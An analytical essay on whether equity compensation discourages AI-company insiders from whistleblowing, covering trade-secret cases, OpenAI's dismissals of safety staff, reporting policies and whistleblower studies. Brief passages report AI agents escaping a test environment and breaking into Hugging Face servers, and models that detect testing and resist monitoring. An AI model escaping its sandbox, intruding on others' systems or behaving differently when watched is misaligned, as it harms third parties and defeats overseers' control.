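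| Takes a similar job with an ordinary $1 million grant | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Goes to a newspaper, is dismissed and finds no job with equity | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |

Newspapers don't normally pay their sources. Regulators can sometimes pay an award, but only if a case succeeds, which may take years. Competition for staff therefore weakens equity as a reason not to change employer much more than as a reason not to speak out. It favours the departures that put a company's secrets most at risk, since a researcher who joins a rival will be solving the same problems there.

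California makes it easy for workers to join a competitor. Its law has voided most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 workers have been able to sue employers that try to use them, even in contracts signed in another state. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because ideas spread as engineers changed jobs. Employers elsewhere have more power to prevent such moves. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was barring some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year, while paying them their full salary.

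Companies in California can't forbid staff to join a competitor, so they have to give them reasons to stay, and unvested equity is the obvious one. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly gave about a thousand researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, payable over two years. An employee who receives one has more to lose by angering the company, so poaching can make it riskier to speak out even though it makes it easier to leave.

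Equity terms can also make it easier for employees to speak up. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would no longer make new employees wait six months before any of their equity vested. The company wanted new staff to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they owned any equity. It was presumably thinking of ambitious research, but the change also protects new employees who raise unwelcome concerns.

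A rival may hire critics who have rare skills. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic hired him within two weeks. But Leike had published an opinion rather than documents, and Anthropic was recruiting people who shared his worries. A new employer would worry that someone who had given internal files to a newspaper might leak its files too.

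A generous offer from a new employer doesn't free a researcher for long. The replacement shares usually vest over several years, so the new employer soon has the same hold over the researcher as the old one did. The researcher may also still own shares in the old company, in which case damaging it would lose them money.

### The Li, Ding and Alfozan cases

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in a federal court in California. It alleged that Li had taken confidential information about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares shortly before resigning. To prevent harm while the case continued, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

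xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of recruiting staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint but let xAI file a new version. xAI had described what its former employees did without pointing to misconduct by OpenAI itself.

The alleged share sale shows a limit of ownership as a safeguard, because employees who have sold their shares no longer lose money when the company does. If xAI is right about the sequence of events, Li had sold much of his stake before the company had any reason to distrust him. Companies that let staff sell early weaken a financial deterrent for both employees who might take secrets to a rival and those who might blow the whistle.

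Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google, where staff can sell their shares on the stock market as soon as they vest. In 2024 a federal grand jury indicted him on four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two companies based in China. He had founded one of them, and the other had allegedly offered him about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares, to be its chief technology officer.

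When prosecutors added charges the following year, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) noted that an indictment "is merely an allegation". In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government, and seven of trade-secret theft. The jury rejected his lawyer's argument that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets, but other defendants are likely to make the same argument when a company's internal controls are loose.

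Ding's shares in Google evidently didn't stop him. One engineer owns a tiny part of a company that size, and the value of his shares would barely change whatever he did. A founder can own a large part of a new company and gain a great deal if it succeeds, so equity in a start-up can tempt people to steal from a company whose shares they also own.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, was arrested on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty. The charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations carries up to five years in prison, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). He is not charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

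Prosecutors have told the court that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, many including discussions of "what may be trade secrets". They also allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who, AsiaOne reports, wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers reply that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

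Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail because he might flee, then released him in November on a $1 million bond. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Until the trial, the case provides evidence that OpenAI found a recording device, but very little evidence of why anyone would put one there.

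### Dismissals over safety disclosures

OpenAI has also dismissed people who say they shared information to make AI safer. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

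Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June that the leak OpenAI dismissed him for was a brainstorming document about preparing for very capable AI. He had checked it for sensitive material and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such systems by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo calling the company's security far too weak to stop foreign theft, and he thought this had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns internally, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

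The dismissals of October 2026 followed an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team, for mishandling sensitive information.

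OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg the staff had given company information, some of it about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests models. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations. It also denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out".

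Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
- Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
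- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

If these accounts are complete, OpenAI treated the three harshly. But if the company has evidence that they passed on technical details METR didn't need, it had a reason to dismiss at least some of them. Employers often avoid publishing the evidence for a dismissal, partly for fear of a lawsuit, so OpenAI's vagueness doesn't show that its case is weak, though it leaves other employees unsure what the three did wrong. Wang thinks they will conclude that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

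Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but the researchers Korbak and Balesni say they were doing work that the company had given them or supported. Whether they count as whistleblowers also matters legally. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, who explains that California protects staff who report to the government, to the police or within their company, but not to private groups or the press. Bullock doubts that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he withholds judgement on whether OpenAI acted fairly.

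The three presumably lost their unvested equity, but they don't mention money in their letter. They ask OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, make sure its models can still be monitored, and tell staff clearly how they may work with safety groups.

### Whether one confidentiality rule can cover theft and safety disclosures

A rule that forbids staff to share confidential information without permission applies to both a thief and a safety researcher, though the people in these cases did, or allegedly did, very different things.

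| Person | Accusation | Alleged beneficiary | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Took xAI's trade secrets | Li and OpenAI | Accused in a civil suit |
| Ding | Stole Google's trade secrets | Ding and interests in China | Convicted by a jury |
| Alfozan | Recorded private conversations | None established | Awaiting trial, pleaded not guilty |
| Aschenbrenner | Leaked confidential information | None | Dismissed in 2024 |
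| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Mishandled sensitive information | None | Dismissed in 2026 |

Criminal law separates some of these cases by intent. To convict someone of ordinary trade-secret theft in the United States, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who sends a draft to three colleagues for comment would be very hard to convict under that test. Confidentiality agreements usually have no such test, and an employer can dismiss someone for breaking one even if they meant well.

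Employers have a fair reason for ignoring a leaker's motives, since they can't verify them and a spy could easily claim to be worried about safety. Information given to a well-meaning safety group can also reach a rival, because the group may have weaker security than the company, and its staff may have friends at competitors or go to work for them. A description of how a model is built would be just as useful to a rival that got it this way.

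But a strict rule is fair only if staff can tell in advance what it forbids. A company can help by sorting information by what a rival could do with it. Sharing weights, code or training methods would need a high level of approval, while sharing safety test results or the facts of an accident would need a much lower one. The company could also name the outside groups that staff may talk to and appoint someone to answer questions within a day or two. An employee who then sent training methods to an unapproved group could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

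Such a rule would have decided most of these cases easily. Li and Ding would have broken it if the accusations against them are true, as a jury found in Ding's case. Aschenbrenner's document would have broken it only if a planning date counts as valuable information, which seems doubtful. The rule would not help much with Korbak's case, because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what he was allowed to tell METR, and the company has not published what he said.

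### Internal reporting policies

The companies say staff with concerns should report them internally first. The Future of Life Institute asked five companies how this works. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered, while the Chinese company Z.ai declined. All four said the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. They also said an employee needs only good faith or reasonable grounds to make a report, not proof. Their other answers varied more.

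| Does the policy... | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exist in a public version? | Yes | No | In part | No |
| cover safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| cover misleading statements about AI capabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| offer anonymity with technical safeguards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| protect reports outside the company? | Yes, if internal routes fail | Yes, if internal routes fail | Yes, if internal routes fail | Only to a regulator |
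| set penalties for people who retaliate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These are the companies' own descriptions, and some are generous. Asked about outside reports, including those to regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI claimed full protection but noted that its policy "specifically protects" reports to government agencies that enforce the law. An employee who relied on the claim of full protection might talk to a safety group and find that the policy covered only reports to those agencies. OpenAI also told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures.

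OpenAI said that its ban on retaliation covers dismissal and cuts in pay or benefits. That should protect unvested equity if the employee can show that the company acted because of the report. Neither OpenAI nor xAI set a deadline for acknowledging or resolving a report, so an employee with shares to sell in the next tender offer may not know whether the investigation will finish first.

Internal reporting suits employees who own shares, because the company can fix a problem before investors hear of it. It also keeps secrets from rivals. But it works only if managers respond. OpenAI staff reportedly warned leaders about security for years before the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to the problem.

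## The view that conscience, fear and law matter more than money

Insiders may hardly think about share prices when they decide whether to speak. On this view, some people disclose because they believe staying silent would be wrong, while others stay silent because they fear punishment, doubt that anyone will act, or don't want to hurt their colleagues. The law matters because it affects how much they have to fear. If this is right, most of those who now keep quiet would still do so if their AI company paid them entirely in cash.

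The insider's sum leaves out doubt about whether anyone will act, but it is easy to add. Let *M* be the most money an insider would give up to have a problem fixed, *a* the chance that disclosing it gets it fixed, and *C* the expected cost to the insider. Someone who cares only about results will speak if

*aM* > *C*

The insider with $2 million in equity and a 10% chance of losing it had an expected loss of $290,000, not counting harm to their career. If they would give up $2 million to have the problem fixed, they will speak only if they think the chance of success is above 14.5%. At a 5% chance, speaking is worth $100,000 to them, so halving the expected loss would not change their decision, but raising the chance to 20% would. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who feels a duty to speak whatever happens.

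### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied why whistleblowers spoke out. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded a motive only when there was good evidence for it.

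The typical whistleblower was a well-educated employee in their mid-forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. Most were managers, executives or other mid-level staff, and at least 90% worked for the organisation they reported.

| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons to speak** | | | |
| Moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
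| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| **Reasons to stay silent** | | | |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one. Many had several motives, and a third held a grudge. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who may have acted purely for money.

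The 27% figure probably understates how much influence money can have, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. But Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of people who had sued drug companies under a law that entitles successful whistleblowers to 15 to 25% of the money recovered. Even these people told researchers that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, though few people would admit to a researcher that they acted for money.

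At least 40% of the 30 worried that nobody would act, and at least 43% feared retaliation. The fear was reasonable, since 57 to 67% faced retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), including 20 to 30% who unjustly lost their jobs. Four people received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half, although at least 17% ended up better off.

Only two people, or 7%, hesitated because of what disclosure might do to the organisation. This seems to count against the idea that shareholders keep quiet to protect their investment, since anyone who stayed silent to protect the share price would belong in this group. However, 13 of the 30 cases concerned government bodies, which have no shares. The study also has no separate category for lost equity, so an employee who feared dismissal because they would lose $2 million in unvested shares would count as fearing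 retaliation. This makes it hard to say that fear matters more than money, because some of the fear at an AI company is about money.

At least 77% of the whistleblowers reported while still working for the organisation, whereas the best-known critics of OpenAI put their names to their criticism after leaving. Equity could explain this difference in timing, but so could the nature of the complaint. Someone who has gradually lost faith in a company has less reason to speak up at once than someone who discovers a fraud, and may resign before explaining why.

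### Why a sample of people who spoke cannot explain silence

The sample includes only people who overcame whatever was holding them back. Suppose that 1,000 employees learn of wrongdoing. Five of the 800 who would lose a lot of equity by speaking up do so, as do 25 of the 200 who have little equity. The employees with little equity are therefore 20 times as likely to speak, but a researcher who studied only the 30 who spoke would find that just five, or 17%, had much equity at stake, and might conclude that equity rarely matters.

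A low figure for a deterrent can therefore mean that it is weak, or that it is so strong that almost nobody overcomes it. Either could explain why only 7% worried about harming their organisation. The 87% figure for moral motives is also hard to interpret, because if the same share of colleagues who stayed silent thought the conduct was wrong, conscience can't explain why some people spoke and others didn't.

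Beri and Baker acknowledge this weakness. They looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet and used it when judging motives, but it was too patchy to publish. They also say their lists favour famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. This bias may also inflate the retaliation figure, since an employee who reports a problem and sees it fixed without conflict rarely makes the news.

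### What AI company insiders say

AIWI has surveyed staff, which can include people who have never disclosed anything. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. All respondents doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

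These answers fit the view that doubt and ignorance keep people quiet. But AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network, which presumably includes many people who already worry about AI risk. Koch also warned that the small sample might explain why senior staff found risks harder to judge than junior staff did. Even a unanimous answer is weak evidence if few people give it. If 20 randomly chosen insiders all distrusted the government, as many as 14% of all insiders could still trust it. The results also concern only knowledge and trust, so they can't show whether equity matters more or less than either.

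Some respondents feared punishment they could never prove. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the whistleblowing procedure. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had taken the whistleblowing training. If that is true, the company was discouraging people from finding out how to report.

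AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University to ask staff at six AI companies what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The survey includes questions about the industry that only an insider should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. If enough people take part, the results could fill the gap that Beri and Baker's sample leaves.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, had similar doubts. In late 2022 he was an OpenAI customer who volunteered to test GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release. He found the safety measures trivially easy to break, and the staff he reported to would not tell him what they planned to do about it. He had no job or unvested equity at OpenAI to lose, but he still hesitated to take his concerns outside the company. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was, didn't know which regulator would understand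 it, and worried that a newspaper story would only attract more investment to AI.

Labenz asked friends in AI safety for advice, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. Soon after he did, the company removed him from the testing programme for talking to outsiders, which he admits doing. His case shows that uncertainty can delay someone with no equity at stake, though an employee with $2 million in shares might never have gone to the board.

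### Legal uncertainty

Insiders also find it hard to tell what the law protects. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's main statute covers only reports of law-breaking. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous must therefore work out whether releasing it would be illegal.

Small details can decide whether the law protects a whistleblower. Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after reporting research misconduct internally. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in some emails, which later helped them claim legal protection. Google failed to get the case dismissed and then settled. The employee had found a suitable lawyer only because a friend knew one.

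Confidentiality agreements add to the confusion. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that broad agreements deter employees who don't know these agreements are unenforceable. Better information could help these employees without any change to the law or their pay.

### Named and anonymous whistleblowers

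AIWI has also found more than 70 cases of people who did speak out about AI and technology companies. Its *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* covers 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. Most of the named people first raised their concerns inside the company. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who reported on Edward Snowden's documents describes the same order: sources usually complain informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press only when that fails.

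The named whistleblowers fared very differently. Shane Jones, who reported that Microsoft's AI image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, still works at the company. Three others founded organisations that now scrutinise AI. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation but has not found work since, according to AIWI. An insider who read these stories might reasonably conclude that a career can survive whistleblowing, but that winning in court does not guarantee it.

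All 16 anonymous cases date from the year to February 2026, and most concern OpenAI or xAI. AIWI and its partners attribute the anonymity to fear of retaliation. But the collection uses the word "whistleblower" loosely. In the case about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, the sources included senior government officials. Another case comes from a book based on more than 250 interviews.

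Five of the six named people worked for publicly traded companies, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private during the year of the anonymous cases. This pattern is consistent with staff at private companies hiding their names to protect equity they couldn't yet sell. But it is weak evidence, because the public companies have far more employees and AIWI chose which cases to publish.

Anonymity also depends on the company failing to identify the source. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to trace leaks. The team gave it news articles, and it searched internal messages, emails and documents to find out who had access to the information. An employee who knows about such a tool has reason to think discovery is more likely, whether they fear for their shares, their job or their reputation.

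### Loyalty to colleagues

Loss of social standing was the most common deterrent that Beri and Baker could confirm. It affected at least 14 of the 30 whistleblowers, while only two worried about harming the organisation. The whistleblowers therefore seem to have feared what colleagues would think of them more than damaging their employer. The study did not measure loyalty directly, and an employee may keep quiet to spare a friend on the same team without caring much about their own standing or the employer.

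Beri and Baker expect whistleblowing in AI to have serious social consequences because many researchers in San Francisco work, socialise and sometimes live with people from the same few companies. An insider who reports a rushed safety test may be accusing a friend who ran it under pressure. Koch adds that most insiders who become whistleblowers had a good relationship with their employer. They often don't think of themselves as whistleblowers when they first take a concern over a manager's head, so they don't look for legal advice until they are in trouble.

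Equity can give insiders more reason to be loyal to their colleagues. At a company where employees own shares, a disclosure that lowers the price costs them money, and if it delays a share sale, some of them may be unable to buy a house. Even an insider with no shares could feel bad about that.

### Staff on visas

Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, who can lose the right to live in the United States if they lose their jobs. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor them, change to another immigration status or leave. Someone partway through an application for permanent residence may have to restart part of it. A spouse's right to stay often depends on the same visa.

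Two months is very little time to fight an employer, since a retaliation case can easily take years. A company worried about its own secrets may also hesitate to hire somebody whose dismissal was in the news. The career loss *L* in the insider's sum should therefore be larger for a visa holder than for an American colleague with the same pay and shares. Even a researcher with $30 million in the bank, who can live without a salary, will need another basis for staying in the country.

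Beri and Baker suggest granting foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States created for people who help with criminal investigations. Law enforcement agencies have to request these visas. Beri and Baker mainly want to encourage reports from abroad, such as tips about companies that smuggle AI chips past export controls. An S visa would be much less useful to an engineer in San Francisco reporting something dangerous but legal, because there would be no crime to investigate.

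There is no good evidence on how often visas keep AI staff quiet. If visas matter a lot, foreign employees should speak out less often than citizens with similar jobs and equity. AIWI's new survey might be able to test this, though employees who fear deportation may also be reluctant to fill it in.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

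Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his first shares to vest. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which made it harder for critics to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would lead companies to do later, and about models that were getting harder to monitor and could tell when people were testing them. His posts warned of danger but did not report misconduct. Because he could give that warning without revealing secrets, the posts don't show how Anthropic would treat someone who revealed them.

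Coxon's case can be read as one in which conscience mattered more than money. He could have waited two months to collect some shares before giving the same warning. He also held OpenAI equity, which could lose value if governments took the warning seriously, since they might restrict OpenAI too.

But Coxon may not have given up very much. If his grant was like that of Anthropic's median engineer, six months of equity would have been worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000 at the time of the grant. A sought-after researcher could have received several times more, and the shares may have risen since. By comparison, Kokotajlo thought he was giving up about $2 million that he had already earned. Coxon may also have had money from his OpenAI shares, because OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees the month before he resigned. If he sold any, he could afford to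 go without a salary for a while. If equity buys silence, we would expect people to speak when they have little left to lose at their current employer, and Coxon fits that pattern fairly well.

Evan Hubinger's case is harder to explain on that view. He leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic, and he had not resigned. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe. As a senior employee, he presumably had a great deal of equity at stake.

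Hubinger may have felt safe because his managers held similar opinions. paddo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". An employee risks little by saying what the chief executive also says in public. Hubinger's post is good evidence that large shareholders will talk openly about extinction when the company tolerates it. A better test of Anthropic's tolerance would be its response to an employee who said it had broken one of its own safety rules.

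### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

AIWI's case notes link OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 to her objections to "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says that her objections played no part and that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Her supporters can point out that she lost her job within weeks of criticising a launch. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern in which AI companies punish people who speak up. If they are right, she is a clear example of someone acting on conscience despite the financial risk, since a senior executive probably had a lot of unvested equity.

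The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because objecting to risky launches is part of a safety executive's job. Someone who raises a serious objection every month will always have raised one within a month of being dismissed, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Better evidence would include whether the male employee complained before or after she objected to the product, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI had treated other executives who faced similar complaints. The company could also have had mixed motives, since a genuine complaint can give managers a convenient reason to dismiss someone they already wanted to remove.

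## Does stock reduce whistleblowing? What the studies found

The three views predict different behaviour from employees who own stock. If equity buys silence, they should report wrongdoing less often than colleagues who own none. If owning stock makes them protect the company, they should report fraud more often. If conscience, fear and law matter more, how much stock they own should make little difference.

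Most of the research is about accounting fraud at ordinary companies, not danger at AI companies. The best-known study found less whistleblowing at firms that gave employees more stock options. Critics doubt that the options caused this, and experiments have had mixed results.

### Option grants at firms accused of misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied American companies sued by their shareholders for misreporting their finances. They drew the companies from a Stanford database of class actions (lawsuits on behalf of a large group) and covered 1996 to 2011. The sample had 784 cases at 663 firms, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The control group was every firm in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had not faced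 such an allegation.

The researchers wanted to know how many options each firm gave employees below the top executives. Companies rarely publish this number, so researchers infer it from company totals, usually by subtracting what the top executives received. Call and colleagues measured grants as a percentage of the company's shares, so options on 2 million shares at a company with 100 million would be 2%. Posner gives the averages on a blog of the law firm Cooley.

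| Firms | Period | Options granted to staff, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|---|
| Control firms | Whole study | 1.62% |
| Accused firms | Before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused firms | From its start until discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused firms | After it became public | 1.67% |
| Accused firms with an employee whistleblower | During the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused firms without one | During the misreporting | 2.44% |

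The 2.49% must cover a slightly different period or set of firms from the last two rows, since an overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts.

During the alleged misreporting, the accused firms granted 54% more options than the control firms. But they had already been granting 34% more before it began, so nearly two-thirds of the gap was already there. Their grants rose by about 15% once the misreporting began and fell by a third after it became public. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gives 14% as the gap between accused and innocent firms, but that number fits the rise over the accused firms' own earlier grants. Such a rise would be expected if managers were trying to keep staff quiet, but it is modest.

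The most quoted result is that firms without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than firms with one, a ratio of 2.44 to 1.37. The relative gap in the options that staff already held was almost the same, at 6.14% of the company's stock against 3.47%.

The 78% figure compares option grants, not rates of reporting, so it doesn't show that options reduce whistleblowing by that much. Morris says about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower. Suppose that is 66 firms out of 660, and every firm makes either a small grant or a large one. Both of the invented cases below reproduce the published averages of 1.37% and 2.44% almost exactly.

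| Size of grants | Small-grant firms with a whistleblower | Large-grant firms with a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 3% | 54 of 220 (25%) | 12 of 440 (3%) |
| 0.5% or 10% | 60 of 533 (11%) | 6 of 127 (5%) |

In the first case, the chance of a whistleblower is one-ninth as high with a large grant, and in the second it is a little less than half as high. We can therefore learn the direction of the relationship from the averages, but very little about its size.

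### Sloan's reply and the rival explanations

According to Posner, one of the co-authors told the *Wall Street Journal* that "companies compensate you for not speaking up". The paper itself is more cautious and describes its evidence as circumstantial, because the researchers couldn't observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet. In a discussion published in the same issue, Sloan (2016) found the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and wanted further research to rule out other explanations.

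Fast growth could explain why the accused firms granted more options even before they allegedly broke the rules. Fast-growing companies often have little cash to spare, so they pay staff in options. They also face pressure to meet investors' high expectations, which tempts managers to exaggerate. Growth might also explain the shortage of whistleblowers, if growing firms employ many newcomers who are slow to recognise a fraud.

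According to *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019), Sloan suggested two explanations of this kind. Firms short of cash may be more likely both to manipulate their earnings and to pay in options. Alternatively, managers who have inflated the share price may notice that options have become a cheap way to pay people. In either case, grants would rise during a fraud without anyone trying to buy silence.

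Holderness and colleagues tested both of Sloan's explanations and found that neither accounted for their results. But they studied how much companies manipulate their earnings, not whether staff report it, so the explanations could still apply to whistleblowing.

Employees' opinions of the company may also affect whether they blow the whistle. Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, asked whether options are popular with firms because ordinary staff are optimistic about the share price. Optimists would also be less likely to suspect their managers of fraud. Resentment could make whistleblowing more likely. The blog Ethics Sage describes research in which employees were more likely to blow the whistle when executives earned vastly more than everyone else. A third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases had a grudge, and a firm that grants options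 widely may simply have fewer such employees.

Causation could also be reversed, because a whistleblower may end a fraud before staff accumulate more options. If two firms each grant 2% a year and nobody cashes in, staff will hold 4% at the firm where a colleague exposes the fraud after two years and 6% at the firm where it runs for three. That resembles the published gap in holdings, even though the firms' pay policies are identical. Early exposure would not explain a gap in yearly grants. If managers grant more options because they already fear a whistleblower, a simple comparison would make options look less effective at discouraging whistleblowing than they are.

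Call and colleagues could only study firms that shareholders had sued, so their data leave out frauds that nobody discovered. If options are very effective at keeping employees quiet, the firms with the most silent staff may never have appeared in the data, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one. But the missing frauds could also make options appear to silence employees when they don't. Suppose that 1,000 firms with large grants and 1,000 with small grants commit fraud, and that employees are equally likely to speak up in both groups, exposing 50 firms in each. Investors and journalists pay more attention to the fast-growing firms with large grants, and catch another 400 of those but only 150 of the others. In the resulting sample, 11% of the large-grant firms have a whistleblower (50 of 450), compared with 25% of the small-grant firms (50 of 200).

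Some of the accused firms may also have committed no fraud, which would leave their employees with nothing to report. Shareholders often sue after a sharp fall in the share price, whether or not the firm did anything wrong.

Finally, each employee's stake looks too small to be a strong reason to stay silent. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, raising grants from 1.37% to 2.44% of its stock would give the average employee options on about $2,100 more stock. Even a total holding of 6.14% comes to about $12,300 per person, and a 30% fall in the share price would cost that person at most $3,700. Few people would help cover up a fraud for that much money, though many might do so to keep their job.

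The average could be misleading because it combines everyone below the top executives. A finance manager who knows about the fraud might hold fifty times as many options as a warehouse worker who doesn't. If managers direct the extra grants to the few people who know, a small increase in the total could be a large bribe for each of them. Testing this would require records of what each employee received.

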